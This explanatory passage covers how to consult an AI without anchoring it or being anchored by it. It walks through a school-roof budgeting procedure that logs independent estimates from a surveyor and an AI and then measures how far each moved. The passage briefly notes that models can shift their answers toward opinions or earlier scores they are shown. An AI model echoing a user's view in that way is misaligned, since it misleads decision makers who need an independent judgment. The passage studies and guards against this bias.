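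Decision makers should give the AI all the relevant facts, but they can leave out their opinions. A doctor can give it a patient's symptoms and test results without adding "I think it's pneumonia". This separation is never perfect, because opinions affect which facts people mention. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may describe the cough and fever but forget to mention the swollen leg, which could point to a blood clot. It would be better to send the AI the full record, or to have someone with no opinion on the case write the summary.

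Showing a model earlier scores or labels involves the same trade-off. In the compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of 222 errors by an older classifier without being shown its labels, more than when it was shown them. But it also mislabelled 52 of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. Replacing the old labels with GPT-4.1's answers would therefore have introduced about as many errors in these two groups as it removed. An answer formed without the earlier label works better as a second opinion than as a replacement, with a person reviewing the cases where the two labels differ.

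If a second evaluation of revised work is meant to check the first evaluator, the prompt should omit the earlier score and the reasons for it. If it is meant to find out whether the writer fixed a particular fault, the evaluator needs a description of the fault but not the score.

### A procedure for one decision

Suppose a council has to budget for repairs to a school roof. A surveyor makes the final decision with advice from an AI. The council wants the best possible estimate, and afterwards wants to know how much the surveyor and the AI influenced each other.

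| Step | In this example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the facts in one file, without anyone's estimate. | Photographs, measurements and the roof's age | Experiments on sycophancy and earlier scores support leaving estimates out. |
| 2. The surveyor records an estimate, a likely range and reasons. | £80,000 | Experiments show that seeing advice first changes people's own judgments. |
| 3. Software sends the file to the AI in five fresh sessions and saves the median answer. | £120,000 | Fresh sessions remove earlier opinions, and models' answers vary from run to run. The number five is arbitrary. |
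| 4. The surveyor and the AI each receive the other's estimate and reasons. | They are £40,000 apart. | Good advice usually improves estimates, but no experiment above tested a mutual exchange like this one. |
| 5. Both revise, and software saves the new answers beside the old ones. | Surveyor £100,000, AI £105,000 | The weight of advice is a standard measure of how far each moved. |
| 6. The surveyor decides, and later learns the actual cost. | Budget £100,000, cost £98,000 | Evidence that feedback improves reliance on AI is weak. |

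In step 5, the surveyor moved £20,000 of the £40,000 gap toward the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5, and the AI moved £15,000 toward the surveyor's, a weight of 0.375. Their revised estimates are only £5,000 apart, and a council that saw only these could easily mistake them for independent confirmation. The original £40,000 gap is a better guide to how uncertain the cost was before the two exchanged reasons.

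The gap may have narrowed for good reasons. The surveyor might have forgotten the price of scaffolding, and the AI might not have known that a local supplier sells slate cheaply. The council can check these reasons if both parties write them down when they revise. But the software should log the estimates, because people are poor at judging how much advice has influenced them. The analysts in the farming trial rarely mentioned their agent, and Koehler and Beauregard's students could not set aside estimates they had seen.

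If the gap is unusually large, the council could ask a second surveyor for an estimate based only on the file. Simulations of the hybrid confirmation tree give some support to this approach for yes-or-no decisions. For costs, the council would have to choose its own threshold, such as a difference of more than 20%, and adjust it as it learned how often the extra estimate changed the budget.

One roof can't show whether the surveyor was right to move halfway to the AI's estimate. Over many repairs, the council can use both parties' first answers to measure how widely each party's errors vary and how correlated they are, then calculate the best weight for the AI's estimate. Even after 50 repairs, if the measured correlation were zero, the true correlation could still be almost 0.3 in either direction. The surveyor's first answers may also drift toward the AI's as the surveyor learns from it,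 so old measurements of the correlation would gradually become outdated.

The procedure takes longer than asking a chatbot and signing the result. For minor damage such as a broken window, either the surveyor's estimate or the AI's would be enough.
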